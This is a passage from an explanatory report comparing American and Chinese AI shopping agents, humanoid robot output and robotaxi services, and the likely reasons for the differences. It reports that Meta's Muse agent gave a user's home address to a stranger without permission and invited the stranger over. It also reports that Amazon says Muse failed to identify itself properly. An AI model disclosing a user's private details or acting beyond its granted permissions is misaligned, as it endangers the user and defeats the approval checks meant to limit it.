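| 29 September 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | Pro ($100 a month) and some business subscribers | Read-only research and tasks the user has allowed |
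| 2 December 2026 | Dots (OpenAI) | Plus subscribers ($20 a month) | The same |

American companies sold the first products, but only to small groups of paying enthusiasts. China's lead was in free agents connected to a large shopping and payment business. Anyone with Alibaba's free app could shop through Qwen eight months before Meta launched Muse. ByteDance also gave its agent control of a whole phone in 2025, but other companies' apps blocked it within days.

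### How many people use them

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, about one in 40, set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Many people try a free product once and never return. A few weeks after the launch, just over 3 million people were giving Muse at least one instruction a week, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said about a quarter of those who had set it up used it daily. That would be roughly 2.5 million people.

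OpenAI has a larger potential audience, with 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026), but only paid plans include Dots. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that even subscribers to the $20 plan had to wait two months after the launch.

The best Chinese figure comes from Alibaba, which reported in February 2026 that people had placed more than 120 million orders through Qwen in six days, or twelve for every Muse account that existed in October. The orders show that Alibaba could handle agent shopping at this scale months before Muse existed. But they came during a New Year promotion that paid for people's bubble tea, so they are weak evidence that people would keep shopping this way with their own money.

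Choosing a drink from a shop on Alibaba's own platform is also easier for an agent than working across many companies' websites. Among agents that do the harder task, Muse's weekly users far outnumber the 30,000 Doubao phones and the 85,000 copies of OpenClaw that SecurityScorecard found in China. But those Chinese counts are older and leave out many of the ready-made agents that technology companies offer.

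There is even less evidence about the work agents complete. Zuckerberg said that more than a quarter of the active users who bought something through Muse spent over $200 per purchase on average, which suggests that some people trust it with larger purchases. Others connect it to their email and calendars. OpenAI's examples for Dots are also household tasks. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes an agent that notices a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. None of these companies has published the share of tasks that its agent finishes correctly in ordinary use.

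People may also do some of the work that users credit to an agent. Meta used human contractors to handle calls for Muse in an internal experiment, then rolled it back after employees raised privacy concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026).

### When the agents stop and ask

Before acting, Muse proposes the action to a separate system called Sentinel, which allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A user can let Muse read a calendar without letting it make changes, or limit a permission to one purchase or one week. To keep users from approving requests without thinking, Meta did not make Muse ask about every small step. Muse does ask before sending an email or completing a purchase, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that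 can shop*.

This design resembles the three classes of decision in item 6 of China's Implementation Opinions. Meta has had to work out details that the Chinese authorities left open, and it has made mistakes. TechSpot reports that Muse gave a user's home address to a stranger on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited the stranger over. A purchase check would not have prevented this, because no payment was involved.

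OpenAI lets Dots look for useful things to do without instructions, but limits them to read-only tools. During this background research, an agent cannot send messages, change a connected app or control a browser. The user can allow it to do more, although purchases always need approval and users must change their own passwords.

ChatGPT Wallet adds another check when a Dots user buys something. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, describes the steps:

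1. The user reviews the items, the total and the card.
2. The user approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what the agent may buy.
3. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

If the Beijing traveller's agent worked this way, the dishonest hotel could not steal her card number from it, but she could still approve a bad room. OpenAI also expects users to eventually hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

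ByteDance's phone agent likewise handed control back to its user at payment, and Qwen's users confirmed their own orders. Companies in both countries had their agents stop at about the same point, though no national rule required it. Fear of fraud and angry customers probably explains this better than regulation does.

### What China's robot figures count

At a press conference on 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, the head of MIIT's science and technology department, said that China had developed more than 400 humanoid models and produced more than 40,000 units by the end of June. The ministry expected production to pass 100,000 in 2026 (Zhang, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*).

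The 100,000 clearly refers to one calendar year, but the 40,000 could mean either production in the first half of 2026 or all the humanoids China had ever made. The second reading fits industry shipment estimates better. The research firm Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoids, most of them Chinese, were shipped worldwide in 2025. If the 40,000 is a running total, China made perhaps 25,000 in the first half of 2026.

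Output at AgiBot, the Shanghai maker that led the market in 2025, suggests that China's total for the half-year was closer to 25,000 robots than 40,000. AgiBot made its 5,000th robot in December 2025, and China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) reports that it had reached 15,000 by June. The roughly 10,000 robots it made in those six months would be 40 percent of 25,000, close to the 39 percent share that Omdia gave it for 2025. A total of 40,000 is possible, because the ministry may count small makers that Omdia missed, but it is less likely because AgiBot's share would have dropped to 25 percent while its output was rising quickly.

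Either way, China would have to produce humanoids much faster to meet the forecast for the year, making 60,000 to 75,000 in the second half. AgiBot expects to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, so it would need to ship at least three times as many in the second half as it made in the first.

The official count also covers very different machines. About 1,400 of AgiBot's first 5,000 robots came from a wheeled series. Unitree's popular G1 walks on two legs but is only about 1.3 metres tall, and its basic version can carry about 2 kg in each arm. It is well suited to a university laboratory but poorly suited to lifting crates in a warehouse.

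### Who buys the robots

Unitree, a large maker, earned nearly three-quarters of its humanoid revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from research and education, and less than a tenth from industry, according to the prospectus for its share listing. Other companies rent humanoids out for exhibitions, weddings and shows, which brings the industry income while its robots are still better at dancing than at work. AgiBot helped set up a rental platform in December 2025.

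State training grounds also buy robots. UBTech, a Shenzhen company that makes full-sized humanoids for factories, won several large contracts in late 2025 to equip data-collection centres. One, in the city of Zigong, was worth 159 million yuan. These sales help a maker improve its robots, but the robots in the centres do not yet replace anyone's labour.

The known state programmes still account for a minority of the expected output. If each of the 70 training grounds running in June had 100 robots, as a large site does, they would hold 7,000. Adding the 10,000 robots in the June campaign's target gives 17,000, about a sixth of the 100,000 humanoids that MIIT expects in 2026. The state's full share must be larger, since most Chinese universities are public and many local governments subsidise private buyers. The rest must go to laboratories, rental firms or exporters, or remain unsold in warehouses.

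The ministry has reported progress in getting robots into workplaces. Wei said that companies were testing and deploying them in more than 300 priority settings, including warehouses, restaurants and shops. If each setting had ten robots, as in the campaign's sample plan, there would be about 3,000 in total.

### Tesla, Figure and work on the factory floor

American makers ship far fewer humanoids than Chinese makers. Omdia estimated that Tesla, Figure AI and Agility Robotics each shipped about 150 in 2025, when AgiBot alone shipped more than 5,000. Tesla had planned to build about 5,000 Optimus robots that year. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that Optimus was still in development and was not yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories.

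The gap in useful work looks much smaller. Figure reported that its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina over eleven months of 2025 and loaded more than 90,000 metal parts. In a June 2026 showcase, eight AgiBot robots loaded and unloaded parts on a tablet production line in Nanchang for six days without a break. That is 1,152 robot-hours, slightly less than Figure's total.

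AgiBot reached that point in under a week, which is a sign of faster progress. It says its first workstation took four months and each additional one takes one or two weeks. But its robots were still in what China Daily calls "prototype validation". Both accounts come from companies that sell robots, and neither shows what the same work would have cost with people or ordinary machines. China is far ahead in manufacturing humanoids, but the evidence that it leads in using them profitably is much weaker.

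### Robotaxis as a check

Driverless taxis are a useful comparison because passengers pay for completed trips, which are a better measure of use than fleet size. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, is the largest American operator. Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese search company Baidu, is its closest Chinese counterpart.

| | Waymo | Apollo Go |
|---|---|---|
| First paid public rides with nobody at the wheel | October 2020, Phoenix | August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing |
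| Fleet, late 2025 | About 2,500 cars | More than 1,000 cars |
| Weekly rides, late 2025 | About 450,000 in December | More than 250,000 in October |

Waymo started nearly two years before Apollo Go and was carrying more passengers, although its weekly figure comes from an investor's letter. Apollo Go's cars seem to have been about as busy as Waymo's, so the difference came mainly from fleet size. Baidu's total includes some rides outside mainland China.

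The gap between the two countries was narrower than the gap between the two companies. China's Pony.ai and WeRide each had about 1,000 robotaxis around the turn of the year, though some of WeRide's were in the Middle East. Tesla's American service, which began in June 2025 with an employee in each car to watch for trouble, was still small. China therefore probably had more robotaxis than the United States, but the number of rides may have been roughly equal.

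Operators in both countries planned to grow quickly in 2026. Waymo aimed for a million paid rides a week by the end of the year, and Pony.ai aimed for more than 3,000 cars, so the balance may have changed since. But this history does not support a general rule that China launches first.

### What explains the differences in pace

Supply chains are the best-supported explanation for China's lead in humanoids. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for a Tesla Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. That year Unitree, which makes many of its own motors and gears and can buy others nearby, announced a small humanoid for $5,900. A university with a modest grant could afford one, and sales to universities gave Unitree a reason to build more.

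A machine that works unsupervised in public needs good software, however cheap its hardware is. Baidu's latest robotaxi costs less than $30,000 by the company's account, far below common estimates for Waymo's modified Jaguars, yet Waymo launched first and carried more passengers. Its advantage was the software, which Google had been developing since 2009. Robotaxi companies need working software before they can sell rides, whereas humanoid makers can sell thousands of robots to laboratories before the software is ready.

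State demand probably matters most for large, expensive humanoids that few private factories would buy yet. UBTech's contracts are direct evidence of this. State demand cannot explain most of Unitree's sales, and it explains even less about agents. Longgang's subsidies for OpenClaw went to developers, and Qwen's millions of orders depended on Alibaba's own marketing budget.

Regulation explains little of the difference between China and the United States. Neither country required humanoid makers to get each model's abilities approved before sale. The FCC banned new foreign robots only in July 2026, after China had built its lead, though the ban will now make it harder for Americans to buy the cheapest robots. Waymo runs some of its largest services in California, which has stricter permit rules for robotaxis than most states.

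Agents also reached users in both countries without a special licence. China's filing rules did not stop Qwen or the Doubao phone from launching, and no American agency had to approve Muse or Dots. Regulation did delay Dots in Europe, where OpenAI launched it two months late because regulatory approvals took extra time, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

Older rules can still stop an agent from doing a particular task. In November, United Airlines announced that it would block agents from booking flights and managing reservations. *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that one reason is that a person must confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned items such as explosives. That is a good reason to make the passenger answer the question, but it does not explain why an agent may not buy the ticket.

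The structure of the large platforms explains more. Qwen could work inside Alibaba's own services, while Meta's Muse has to work in other companies' shops. Amazon has blocked Muse, arguing that the agent failed to identify itself properly, and is also trying to keep out Google's and OpenAI's agents. Constantin says JPMorgan and the broker Charles Schwab block agents too.

WeChat, Taobao and the Chinese banks gave the Doubao phone much the same reception. Platform structure therefore differs more between companies than between countries. In either country, a firm that owns the whole chain can launch a shopping agent quickly, while one that depends on its rivals struggles. Meta adds to the conflict by planning to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A retailer such as Amazon has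 little reason to share its customers on those terms.

Model quality helps explain why American agents came first, since Operator and its successors needed models that could follow a long task across unfamiliar websites. The cost of running those models then slowed the agents' spread. OpenAI limited Dots to its more expensive plans because Dots used so much computing power. It could offer them for $20 after it began sending easier tasks to cheaper models and released GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on demanding everyday tasks. Meta accepted the cost sooner and gave Muse away, expecting to earn the money back from sales fees and subscriptions.

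Chinese companies had a price advantage here in the spring, when one software founder estimated that their models were far cheaper to use with OpenClaw than foreign ones. A cheap model that fails half the time may be good enough for ordering tea, but not for handling someone's money. As American models get cheaper and Chinese ones get better, the Chinese advantage in price and the American advantage in quality should both shrink, and access to other companies' shops, banks and apps will matter more.
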